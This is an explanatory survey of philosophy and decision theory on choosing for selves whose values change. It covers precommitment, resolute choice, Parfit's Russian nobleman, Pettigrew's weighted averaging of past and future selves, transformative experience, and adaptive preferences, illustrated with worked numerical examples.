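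Economists, including Hammond in 1976, had usually treated the story as an example of changing tastes. Hammond now treats it mainly as an example of discovering possibilities missing from the sailors' model. The distinction matters because advice to be more sophisticated would not have helped the first sailors, who had no reason to suspect that their preferences would change and so could not have planned for it.

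Precommitment can also be an everyday arrangement. Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a pension scheme that starts taking contributions in a month and requires a month's notice to leave. Early withdrawal also carries a significant penalty, so a saver who joins may no longer prefer to spend a contribution on a treat, even when the treat is close at hand.

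### Sticking to the plan without being bound

Resolute choice, an idea the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in 1990, is meant to provide the benefits of binding oneself without an external constraint. A resolute chooser knows that he will want to continue with the drug, decides beforehand to stop, and then stops because that was his plan.

One objection is that the man may be unable to do it, since addiction is partly a loss of the power to act on such decisions. Another is that even if he is able, it is unclear why he should. Strotz held that it is irrational to follow a plan that is no longer the best one merely because it once was.

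McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier answer that we should judge a person's way of deliberating as a whole instead of each act separately. They apply this to Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. But by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, and if you know this tonight, you can hardly form the intention. Someone who reliably carries out her plans can form it and get the money. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that once she has made the plan, it is rational for her to drink the toxin. Critics find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the theory.

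Even if McClennen and Gauthier are right about the toxin, the addict is a harder case. The woman who drinks the toxin wanted the million dollars the night before and is still glad to have it in the afternoon. But the main benefit of the addict's resolution is avoiding addiction, and after trying the drug he no longer sees that as a benefit.

Michael Bratman, another defender of resolute planning, asks how a person will see matters when the plan is over. Someone who means to save for retirement but spends each contribution will later regret it, which gives her a reason to resist spending each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bratman does not treat regret as decisive in every case. Still, his test works well for passing temptations and much less well for lasting changes of values. If the addict remains content with his addiction, he will not regret continuing it, and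 he may even regret having stopped.

### The Russian nobleman

In Derek Parfit's best-known example of a lasting change, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind.

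In the version in Pettigrew's book draft, the husband does lose his ideals. When his father dies and the land is about to pass to the peasants, he asks his wife to void the document so that he can have the land himself. Parfit expects us to agree that she should refuse. This is puzzling because someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young socialist, so he cannot release her from a promise she made to someone else.

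*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than this and that Parfit's view of persons would be difficult to live by. One difficulty is that if the older man is too different from the younger one to cancel the promise, it is unclear why he should have to pay the younger man's debts or inherit the estates at all.

Our sympathy for the young man may also come more from his ideals than from his being the earlier self. Suppose a young landowner who despises the peasants signs a document to prevent them from ever owning the land, then becomes a socialist at fifty. Few people would want his wife to hold him to it. If our verdict depends on which values are better, the original example gives little support to a general rule that earlier selves may bind later ones.

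Pettigrew considers another case, with no promise and nobody else involved, so the question of who may release whom does not arise. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. If he signs, he cannot reverse the decision. He likes the idea now, but he expects that by retirement he will prefer to keep the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, because a future self whose values differ so much from his present ones should get less weight.

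Odysseus's case is easier than the nobleman's or Fernando's. He wants the ropes before he hears the Sirens, objects to them only while he can hear the song, and can be glad of them again afterwards. The nobleman and Fernando may hold their new values for the rest of their lives, so there may never be a later self who approves of the binding.

### Commitment or flexibility

Strotz wondered why people don't bind themselves more often, and his answer was that they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have. This uncertainty also makes them willing to pay to keep their options open.

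Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, asked how a person ranks menus of options when she will choose one item later. He assumed that a larger menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. She may then strictly prefer a menu with both tea and coffee to a menu with either one alone. If she already knew which drink she would choose, the other would add nothing. Kreps proved that a person with such preferences behaves as if she is uncertain about her future tastes.

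Suppose a man likes tea now. He has a 60% chance of still liking it next year and a 40% chance of having switched to coffee. The drink he likes is worth 10 and the other is worth 2. He can keep both drinks available next year or commit to one of them. If both are available, he will choose whichever he likes at the time.

If his later taste is the one that counts, keeping both options is worth 10, because he will get the drink he likes either way. Committing to tea is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If only his present taste counts, tea is worth 10 and coffee 2, even if his taste changes. Committing to tea is then worth 10, while keeping both options is worth only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, because there is a 40% chance that his later self will choose coffee.

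| Arrangement | Later taste has authority | Only present taste counts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both options | 10 | 6.8 |
| Commit to tea | 6.8 | 10 |
| Commit to coffee | 5.2 | 2 |

The man would give up as much as 3.2 to keep his options open in one case and as much as 3.2 to close them in the other, even though the forecast is the same in both. A greater chance of change widens the disagreement. If the chance of switching to coffee were 80%, both differences would be 6.4. So to work out what commitment is worth to him, a person must decide which of his tastes has authority, as well as estimate the probabilities and the strengths of his preferences.

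Kreps's assumption fits only the first column of numbers, since a smaller menu is better in the second. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended his theory so that a person may prefer commitment in some circumstances. Their theory can describe both Odysseus and someone who likes a long menu. But it represents how a person already ranks menus, so it can't determine whether the nobleman is entitled to restrict his older self's choices.

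Flexibility can be valuable even if only present values count, because a person may change his mind for reasons that his present self would accept. Suppose half of the 40% chance that the man switches is the chance that he learns tea makes him ill. In that event coffee would be worth 10 and tea 2 even by his present standards. Committing to tea is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Keeping both is also worth 8.4, because he makes the wrong choice by his present standards only in the 20% of cases where his taste alone has changed. The nobleman's document has the same weakness as committing to tea. It protects the peasants from his greed, but it would also stop him from acting on a discovery that another arrangement would help them more.

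Strotz did not think economists could settle who has authority by respecting the consumer's own wishes, because those wishes can conflict, as when a man sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who control an estate one after another, each with his own favourites. He suggested letting people bind themselves if the commitment starts a couple of years later, since they can judge fairly between two dates when both are distant. This is sensible advice about impatience, but it does not help with the nobleman, who is not impatient and whose commitment also starts years later.

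### Sure losses

Some philosophers and economists argue that a rational person's preferences should not reverse, because anyone whose preferences do can be led into a sure loss. The argument is related to the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described in 1955. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a dollar for each of three trades and end up with the same computer and three dollars less.

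Changing preferences can have a similar effect. In an example from Pettigrew, someone is offered a friend's spare ticket to one of two musicals on the same evening. He prefers *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon. Suppose *In the Heights* is free, but he pays £5 for *Hamilton* in the morning and another £5 to swap in the afternoon. He has then spent £10 on a ticket he could have had for nothing.

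A sophisticated chooser would avoid this particular loss. If he knew that he could swap in the afternoon and would want to, he would see no point in paying for *Hamilton* in the morning and would take the free ticket. A resolute chooser would pay £5 for *Hamilton* and keep it. The example therefore shows that naive choice is risky if someone is ready to exploit it, but it doesn't show that changing preferences are irrational.

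Pettigrew argues that the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. It is irrational to choose an option that is certain to leave you worse off than another, but having preferences that might lead you to make that choice is not the same as making it. The friend may never offer the tickets. No alternative set of preferences would do better in every situation. If Pettigrew had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved £10 in the example. But if the morning's choice had been final, those preferences would have given him the musical he in fact wanted less that morning.

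He compares this with a well-known argument about probabilities. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. They will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and sell for £4 a bet that pays £10 if Andi is under six feet. These two trades leave them £5 down. If Andi is under five feet, the payouts cancel out, and if Andi is over six feet, there are none. If Andi's height is in between, they lose another £10. So they lose at least £5 whatever Andi's height.

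Pettigrew accepts that beliefs like these are irrational, but for a further reason. A single alternative set of beliefs would do better on average across all the bets the person might face, whatever Andi's height. We can calculate that average because the money is worth the same to the person throughout. When preferences change, there is no such fixed standard, so whether the day went well depends partly on whether we judge it by the man's preference for *Hamilton* or his preference for *In the Heights*.

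Two people could lose money on the tickets in the same way. Two friends with opposite tastes who took turns controlling one ticket might each pay £5 to change it. Together they would waste £10, though neither need have been irrational. The comparison holds only in part, because most people can predict and influence their later selves better than they can a friend. If a man knows in the morning that he will swap the ticket in the afternoon, paying for *Hamilton* is a mistake by his own morning standards. Pettigrew therefore defends people whose values change, but they still need to plan for the change.

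## Which self's values should decide

Fernando's pension and the nobleman's estate both raise the question of how much a later self's values should count. Aneri's choice between conservation and the police is harder, because it also determines what her later self will value. Suppose she now rates conservation work at 10 and police work at 6. Joining the police would make her more conformist, and she would then rate police work at 11. Conservation work would leave her values as they are.

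| | Rating by her present self | Rating by the self she would be in that career |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation work | 10 | 10 |
| Police work | 6 | 11 |

Conservation is better by 4 according to her present values, but police work is better by 1 if we judge each career by how well it would suit the person doing it.

### Only present values count

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a view he called the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve the aims she has now. On this view, Aneri should choose conservation, and the officer's rating of 11 doesn't matter.

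Parfit argued for the theory by challenging its main rival, the self-interest theory, on which a person should care equally about every part of her own life. On that view, a stranger's interests give Aneri a reason to act only if she cares about them, but the interests she will have in twenty years give her a reason whether or not she cares. Parfit asked why the two should differ, since if a reason can apply to one person and not to another, perhaps it can also apply at one time and not at another.

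Past desires strengthen the challenge. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, Parfit recalls that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. Few people think this desire gave him a reason to write poems once he had lost interest. But if a desire stops counting once a person has lost it, it is unclear why one they have not yet formed should count.

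Pettigrew objects that the theory gives the present self too much power over later selves. Under the theory, a man who cares only about money would have no reason to form a friendship that would teach him to care about people, unless it also made him richer. The theory also seems to imply that Erik, who loves theme parks now, should buy a ticket for when he is ninety. A defender can reply that Erik probably already cares about enjoying his old age, so his present aims count against buying the ticket. Parfit also considered a version of the theory in which rationality requires certain aims, and concern for one's own future could be one of them.

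### Present values that look ahead

If Aneri cares now about being content later, the officer's rating can affect her decision without having any authority of its own. Suppose she gives 80% of the weight to her current rating of the work and 20% to her later one. Police work then scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 7, which is still below 10. On this view, someone who didn't care about her own later contentment could give the later rating no weight without making a mistake.

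People can also care about which values they will have. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything, but he would like to value frivolity a little more and could come to do so by spending time with his friend Gail. Under what Pettigrew calls the Utility of Utility Solution, Giang should follow his second-order utilities, which measure how much he wants to have each possible set of values. Pettigrew agrees that this is the right advice for Giang.

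He finds a similar proposal in the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work. Her 2006 paper on "big decisions" discusses irreversible choices that transform the person making them, such as emigrating or having a child. The person knows this when she decides, and she remains aware afterwards of the life she turned down. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could make such a decision rationally in the ordinary sense, because the person may judge by different standards before and after it.

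Second-order utilities can change too. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a man who is deciding whether to adopt a child. He currently spends much of his free time with friends and at an evening club for disabled adults. He prefers this life, and he prefers to be someone who prefers it. If he adopts, both preferences will reverse, so he has to ask which second-order preference to follow. Appealing to third-order preferences may only repeat the problem.

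It is also unclear why second-order values should prevail when they conflict with first-order ones. Pettigrew compares someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C. She has to give up one of these opinions, but the conflict alone doesn't determine which. Giang could likewise resolve his conflict by dropping the wish to be more frivolous. One reply is that reflecting on one's values can expose a fault in them, such as circular preferences. Pettigrew accepts this, but he doubts that we can say what would make already consistent values better. The view therefore works best for people like Giang, whose wishes about their own values are settled. Aneri's probably aren't, since if she becomes an officer and comes to prize conformity, she may well be pleased that she does.

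### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew's own proposal, the Aggregate Utility Solution, counts every self. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. She should value each outcome at a weighted average of the utilities that the selves in that outcome assign to it. If w is the weight on Aneri's present self and we leave out her past, the two careers score:

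Police work: 6w + 11(1 − w) = 11 − 5w

Conservation work: 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10

Police work wins only if w is below 0.2. With equal weights, it loses by 8.5 to 10.

In general, let m be Aneri's present rating of police work, n her present rating of conservation and k the officer's rating of police work. Police work wins if the officer's weight is more than (n − m)/(k − m), which here is 4/5. In one of Pettigrew's examples, m, n and k are 3, 5 and 10, so police work wins whenever her present self's weight is below 5/7, or about 0.71. But he also says that police work would suit the officer only "very slightly better" than conservation suits Aneri now, and a rating of 10 against 5 is not a slight advantage. On figures closer to his description, conservation can win even if her present self has a fairly small share of the weight.

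The selves pool their utilities but not their beliefs. Pettigrew argues that all of a person's selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if the present self relies on the best evidence available now. They share no such aim for their values, and a self whose values the chooser ignored would have a complaint.

The selves could instead vote by ranking the careers. However, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof in 1950 that no method of combining rankings meets three modest conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, not making one voter a dictator, and ranking any two options based only on how the voters rank those two. Pettigrew is willing to drop the last condition, since the number of careers someone places between two others gives some indication of how strongly she prefers one of them. Utilities, however, measure that strength directly.

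Pettigrew's argument for averaging is that a group's valuation should be no further from its members' valuations than necessary. Suppose Omar values an evening at the cinema at 3 and an evening of darts at 6. Pepijn values them at 8 and 9, and Quentin at 6 and 3. It would be odd to say that the group values the cinema at 6 and darts at 1, because a valuation of 6 and 4 is closer to all three men's valuations. Pettigrew shows that for any valuation that is not a weighted average of the members' valuations, some weighted average is closer to all of them, if we measure distance as we would on a map. The argument does not determine what the weights should be.

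The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Maura and Noni can stay at home, which both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and a political drama set in the city at −5, and Noni's values are the reverse. Each is 75% confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1. The average is 1, so they should go. But if we first average their values for each kind of film, both kinds have a value of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so they should stay at home.

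The same reversal can occur between two selves who have different information. Pettigrew responds by describing outcomes in so much detail that no possible self cares about anything left out. This is demanding for Aneri, who would have to know what matters to a police officer before becoming one.

### Putting two selves on one scale

Averaging makes sense only if Aneri's 6 and the officer's 11 are on the same scale. A standard way to measure utility assigns 0 to the worst outcome a person can think of and 20 to the best, then uses gambles to place other outcomes between them. If she finds conservation work exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of the worst, it is worth 10 to her. But 0 and 20 are arbitrary, so averaging the results for two selves measured separately might be like averaging a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one. The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised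 this problem for a person's selves in 2015.

The zero point matters more here than for a fixed group of people. If we add 2 to every number one member of such a group assigns, every option's score rises equally and the ranking stays the same. But the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so adding 2 to the officer's numbers raises the score of police work but not of conservation. Police work would then score 13 − 7w and rank above conservation whenever w was below about 0.43, instead of 0.2.

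One proposal for comparing people's values assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Pettigrew objects that a man who kept imagining worse tortures would raise the value of his lemon ice cream. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining oneself in the position of each, but imagining being a later self may be hardest when one's values would change most. Nor can Aneri look for outcomes that both selves value equally, because each complete outcome includes her career, and as a police officer she would value every life in the police more than she does now, and every life in conservation less.

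Pettigrew solves this by matching differences. Suppose Aneri rated an ordinary police job at 6 and the same job with very long holidays at 11. As an officer, she judges that the ordinary job has gained as much value for her as the long holidays would once have added, so it is now worth 11 on the old scale. A second judgement of this kind, about a different outcome, would determine the officer's whole scale. People seem able to make rough comparisons like these, but Aneri has to predict them before she becomes an officer, and the recommendation changes if she is wrong by a couple of points.

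### Choosing the weights

Even with a common scale, Aneri still needs a value for w, and Pettigrew thinks rationality places very few limits on it. Weighting all selves equally seems fair, but a young person has many more future selves than past ones. If each year of a forty-year career counted equally and Aneri's values changed after the first year, w would be 1/40, and police work would win 10.875 to 10.

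Equal weights also favor adapting to bad circumstances too readily. Suppose an activist can either make her society less oppressive or learn to accept it. She now values the society at 2 as it is and at 4 if she improves it, but if she adapted, she would value the unimproved society at 9. With equal weights on one past, one present and one future self, reform scores 4 and adapting scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.33, so equal weights favor adapting. Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present ones, following Parfit's idea that shared memories, beliefs and values often matter more than being the same person.

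Under this proposal, the weight each self gets depends on the values being weighed. Suppose Fernando prefers giving part of his pension to charity by 2 points, while his older self would prefer keeping it by 10. If the present self has a weight of 0.8 and the older self 0.2, the older self prevails by 2.0 to 1.6. If the older self's weight is reduced to 0.1 because its values are so different, the present self prevails by 1.8 to 1.0. Without such an adjustment, a later self with extreme enough values could always outweigh the present one.

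The weights also shift as time passes. Suppose Aneri always gives 0.7 to the self who is choosing and 0.3 to the other. Police work now scores 7.5, so she should turn it down. If she joined anyway and her new values were permanent, the 0.7 would go to the officer's values, and police work would score 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 6 = 9.5. If the officer rated conservation at 4, it would score 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, so by the same rule she should stay in the police. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that people who discount their future selves by connectedness can be exploited. Pettigrew replies, as he does about the tickets for musicals, that being exploitable doesn't make them irrational.

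The values of past selves are the most disputed. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. In an example he attributes to Parfit and James Griffin, a lifelong atheist is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which suggests that his past values count. Pettigrew thinks the man still holds his atheist values and is merely tempted to act against them. Pettigrew contrasts the man with a woman who converts after days spent in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. It seems acceptable for her to call a priest, even though she was an atheist for just as long.

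Pettigrew's better argument for giving weight to a past self's values is based on gratitude. If a grandmother worked long hours to pay for her daughter's schooling, a granddaughter who benefits may reasonably give some weight to what the grandmother wanted. Likewise, someone who benefits from an earlier self's sacrifices may give some weight to that self's values.

A person's earlier and later selves can disagree about the past even when her tastes never change. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person who discounts the future as a series of selves who each rank whole lives, including the part already over. Suppose today's self gives tomorrow 0.9 times the weight of today. Tomorrow's self will agree about the whole life only if she gives the day before about 1.11 times the weight of her own day, and earlier days even more. Hardly anyone values past consumption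 like that. The disagreement affects any judgment of which life was best for her, though it doesn't upset her plans, because she can't change the past.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's theory offers limited practical guidance because so much depends on the weights given to different selves, which it doesn't fix. She adds the example of Fernanda, who would now like to spend 10% of her pension on quirky portraits but will want to give it to charity when she retires. If a self's weight depends on how close its values are to her present ones, Fernanda should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give her older self more weight because that self's values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but only because it permits almost any weights. Burri doubts that any other work in decision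 theory could do much better.

In an earlier blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), Pettigrew made the answer depend on the kind of value. A holiday at a water park matters only to the self who takes it, so only that self's enjoyment should count. A long friendship matters to a person throughout her life, so her present and future selves should all count. But someone who expects to become hostile to immigrants, and who can now choose the immigration policy that will apply in twenty years, should follow his present values, because he regards the later ones as mistaken. This explains the three verdicts well but is less helpful for Aneri, who still has to decide whether self-direction is a taste, a lasting commitment or something everyone ought to value.

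### Regret and approval afterwards

Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think it a poor book and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, by which it would have been good, and wish she had written it.

Suppose she now values a life with the novel at 8 and a life without it at 5. If she writes it, she will come to value a life with it at 4 and a life without it at 6. If she doesn't, her values will stay the same. With weight w on her present self and 1 − w on her future self, writing scores 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w, and not writing scores 5. She should write if w is above 0.25. The 6 doesn't enter the calculation because she would only value a life without the novel at 6 if she had written it.

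In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist discussed a similar case, in which a person will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. He concluded that how someone would have felt about a life he never led is irrelevant to what is prudent. On this view, a choice can be right even if the chooser is certain to regret it.

Approval can mislead in the same way. Elizabeth Harman (2009) examined the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it", which seems sensible for someone deciding whether to go for a run. Pettigrew applies it to Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have a different one. So if she conceives now,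 she will be glad she did, but this is a terrible argument for not waiting.

Suppose Deborah's later self would value life with the child she has at 10, whether she conceives now or waits, while her present self values conceiving now at 2 and waiting at 9. Her later values don't favour either option, so giving any weight to her present values favours waiting.

Pettigrew thinks the reasoning makes the wrong comparison even when both options look equally good beforehand. In another example, a diner chooses between two pills, each followed by a dessert. The first pill makes him love both lemon sorbet and dark chocolate ice cream, the chocolate slightly more, and he then eats the sorbet. The second makes him hate both, the chocolate slightly less, and he then eats the chocolate. He will wish he had chocolate if he takes the first pill, and he will be glad he got chocolate instead of sorbet if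 he takes the second. He should still obviously take the first, because he will love what he eats.

Aneri would probably be glad of her choice whether she joined the police or went into conservation. Later approval is better evidence when the choice does not change a person's values. A run does not usually change what the runner cares about, so if he is glad afterwards, that is evidence that the run was worthwhile by the standards he already had.

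### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

All these calculations assume that Aneri can estimate how much she would value being an officer. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices nobody can make such an estimate. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, such as the taste of durian. A personally transformative experience changes her values. Having a first child can do both. A woman deciding whether to have one can't accurately imagine life as a parent, and even if she could, she would not know whether to judge it by her present values or by a parent's.

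The argument applies to people who decide by working out how much they value each outcome. If utilities only summarise a person's choices, as many economists assume, she does not need to know her utilities before she chooses.

Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovery. A woman may not know what being a parent is like, but she can know whether she wants to find out and to learn who she would become. If she does, having a child can be rational whether or not she turns out to enjoy it. Pettigrew replies that this ignores almost everything that made the decision important. Someone could also avoid Paul's problem by considering only the moral value of each option, and it is unclear why considering only the value of discovery would be better.

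*Choosing to be changed* objects that discovery leaves out a person's commitments and her duties to others. In its main example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what the work will be like, but she knows that she is a doctor who cares about helping people in need, and this gives her a reason to go. The paper acknowledges that Paul allows for such reasons, but argues that Paul puts too much emphasis on what experiences are like. Choosing by one's commitments suits Julia because going to Syria expresses values she already has. It is less useful to someone who might lose her commitments as a result of the choice, because it relies on the present self's commitments and so faces Pettigrew's objection to the present-aim theory.

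Pettigrew instead treats a person's own future utility as one more uncertain fact. Suppose parents' reports suggest that 10% of people would value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. A man who has no better information about himself can calculate an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. If remaining childless is worth 0 to him, having a child is slightly worse in expectation, so he should decide against it. He can decide this without knowing what being a parent is like, because the calculation requires only how much he might value it and how likely each value is.

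Paul objects that someone who decides this way no longer chooses from his own point of view and faces "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Her objection has some merit, because the figures describe other people, and the yogurt experiment found large differences between individuals. But the man is using the figures to estimate his own reactions, as a patient does when she asks how often an operation succeeds. They are a much worse guide than knowing himself would be, but a better one than trying to imagine something he has never experienced.

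Randell (2023) raises a different problem in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*: the risk of becoming someone else can be part of what makes a choice valuable. Mountaineers would value a climb differently if it weren't dangerous. Similarly, a new teacher risks becoming as cynical as some of her colleagues, and part of the worth of a good career may lie in having faced that risk and stayed committed to her students.

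If Randell is right, gambles can't measure the value of such a career. To measure it that way, we look for the chance of the best outcome that would be exactly as good as having the career for certain, and we assume that chances have no value apart from the outcomes they might bring. But a career with a guarantee against cynicism would be a different and perhaps less valuable one. Pettigrew accepts that gambles sometimes mismeasure desires. He also mentions other signs of how much a person wants something, such as how disappointed she would be not to get it, though these are too rough to tell a 10 from an 11.

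The risk can also make an option worse. Aneri may dread becoming someone who prizes conformity, even if she knows the officer she would become wouldn't mind. Her present rating of police work should include that dread. If her rating of 6 leaves it out, the case for joining is weaker than calculated.

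## When reflection improves values and when it only changes them

Aneri's calculation used the officer's rating of 11 but did not account for how she would come to hold it. She might see operations fail because someone ignored the plan, and conclude that conformity matters more than she had thought. Or she might simply absorb her colleagues' attitudes. The rating is the same in both cases, but it seems to deserve more weight if she learned something.

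Three cases help compare possible standards for telling learning from drift. A student who finds classical music dull takes a course in it and comes to love it. A cult isolates a man, wears him down and leaves him devoted to its leader. A prisoner with a long sentence gradually stops wanting to be free. The table shows how four standards classify the simplest version of each case.

| A change is acceptable if | Music student | Cult convert | Prisoner |
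|---|---|---|---|
| the earlier self approves of it | Yes | No | No |
| the later self approves of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it came about in the right way | Yes | No | No |
| an idealised version of the person would approve of it | Probably | Probably not | Unclear |

Only the later self's approval is clearly too lenient here, but slightly different cases cause trouble for the other standards too.

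### Approval by the earlier self

The student chose to take the course, so her earlier self seems to approve of the result. Her reason for taking it is less clear, because she heard nothing good in the music at the time. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, approaches this problem by distinguishing two ways of changing oneself.

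Callard gave up vegetarianism on a visit to relatives in Hungary because she already valued hospitality and thought a good guest should enjoy what her hosts cook. She calls this self-cultivation, which means changing a habit or taste to serve a value one already has. A self-cultivator can see in advance what she will gain, and her new taste passes the absorption test.

When Callard started a doctorate in classics, she could have described her aim only vaguely, as something like a fulfilling life. She began to see the value of the subject by translating thousands of pages, composing Greek prose and learning Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She calls this aspiration, the effort to acquire a new value for its own sake. In her earlier chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she uses "proleptic" for the reasons of someone who knows that her appreciation of a thing is defective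 and wants to improve it.

People can have such reasons because believing that something is valuable is only part of valuing it. Callard follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something also involves responding to it emotionally, tending to see it as giving reasons to act, and having a sense that all these attitudes are warranted. Callard believes opera is valuable, for example, but it doesn't matter enough to her to justify a trip to Germany to hear it. The music student starts with the belief and takes the course to acquire the other attitudes.

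*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book on aspiration, objects that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire to do it. Most people who sign up for a music course probably enjoy some music already, which gives them an ordinary reason to go. But they can't foresee everything they will come to care about, so their earlier selves approve of the attempt without being able to judge the result.

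Approval by the earlier self is also a poor test, because it counts some changes as improvements when they aren't. A man who is tired of doubt might ask the cult to brainwash him. He approves more knowingly than the student does, because he can say exactly what he will believe afterwards. The test also rules out some real improvements. The landowner who despised the peasants and became a socialist at fifty would have been horrified by the change when he was young.

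In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve describes a change in values that involves no coercion or deception. Paul, an artist, rates life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3, on a scale from 0 for the worst life he can imagine to 1 for the best. His values then change through contact with friends or over time, and as a banker he rates the same life at 1. If we kept using 0.3, we would be judging his life by values he no longer holds.

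Families face a similar question when dementia changes what a relative cares about. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether the person's former values should guide their care, given that we ordinarily ignore people's former values when we work out what is best for them.

### Approval by the later self

Voorhoeve argues that using the banker's rating of 1 has the opposite fault of neglecting Paul's present interest in which values he will have. Someone committed to ending world poverty wants to keep caring about it, and would see ceasing to care as a loss even if she knew she would be content afterwards.

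Approval after the fact is also easy to produce. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines brainwashing someone into wanting only to make paperclips, and notes that the same process could make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Requiring his approval both before and after the change would rule out brainwashing him against his will, but the man who volunteered would still pass and the landowner would still fail.

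Another approach is to consider what people want to want, an idea the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971. Gerald Dworkin later defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order desires. Giang, who would like to value seriousness a little less, fits this account well. He is witty enough to join in his friends' jokes but can't see why they value joking, so, like the music student, he wants to hold a value he doesn't yet understand.

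Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but also strongly wishes she had no such disobedient preferences. If she suppresses her dislike, her desires will match her higher-order wish, but she seems more autonomous if she keeps the dislike and gives up the wish to be obedient. A thorough cult would likewise train its converts to want to be devoted.

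Higher-order desires can also conflict with each other. Pettigrew describes someone who wishes he preferred Handel to television talent shows, but hates the snobbery behind that wish. He could endorse a change in his taste at one level and reject it at the next.

### How the change came about

The prisoner resembles the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which a person's belief that some options are out of reach changes her preferences without her noticing. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does not reduce his welfare. Elster objected that a preference caused by the fox's exclusion can hardly justify that exclusion. By the same reasoning, the prisoner's contentment does not justify keeping him in prison.

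Elster thought more highly of character planning, in which a person recognises her limits and deliberately cultivates desires she can satisfy. A prisoner who persuades himself that life outside is worthless is adapting, while one who takes up chess because he can play it in a cell is planning. Elster observed that people who adapt tend to lower their opinion of what they can't have, often further than necessary, while planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have.

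Colburn argues that Elster never explained why adaptation is worse than planning. Colburn's own explanation is covert influence, which occurs when a person necessarily doesn't know the true explanation of their preference. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they hung too high, whereas the chess player can know exactly why he took up the game and still enjoy it. Adaptation can't be worse merely because it is unconscious, since people rarely cultivate hunger or tiredness on purpose, and nobody thinks that wanting food or sleep undermines their autonomy. Friedman's example also rules out the explanation that planning is better because it follows higher-order desires.

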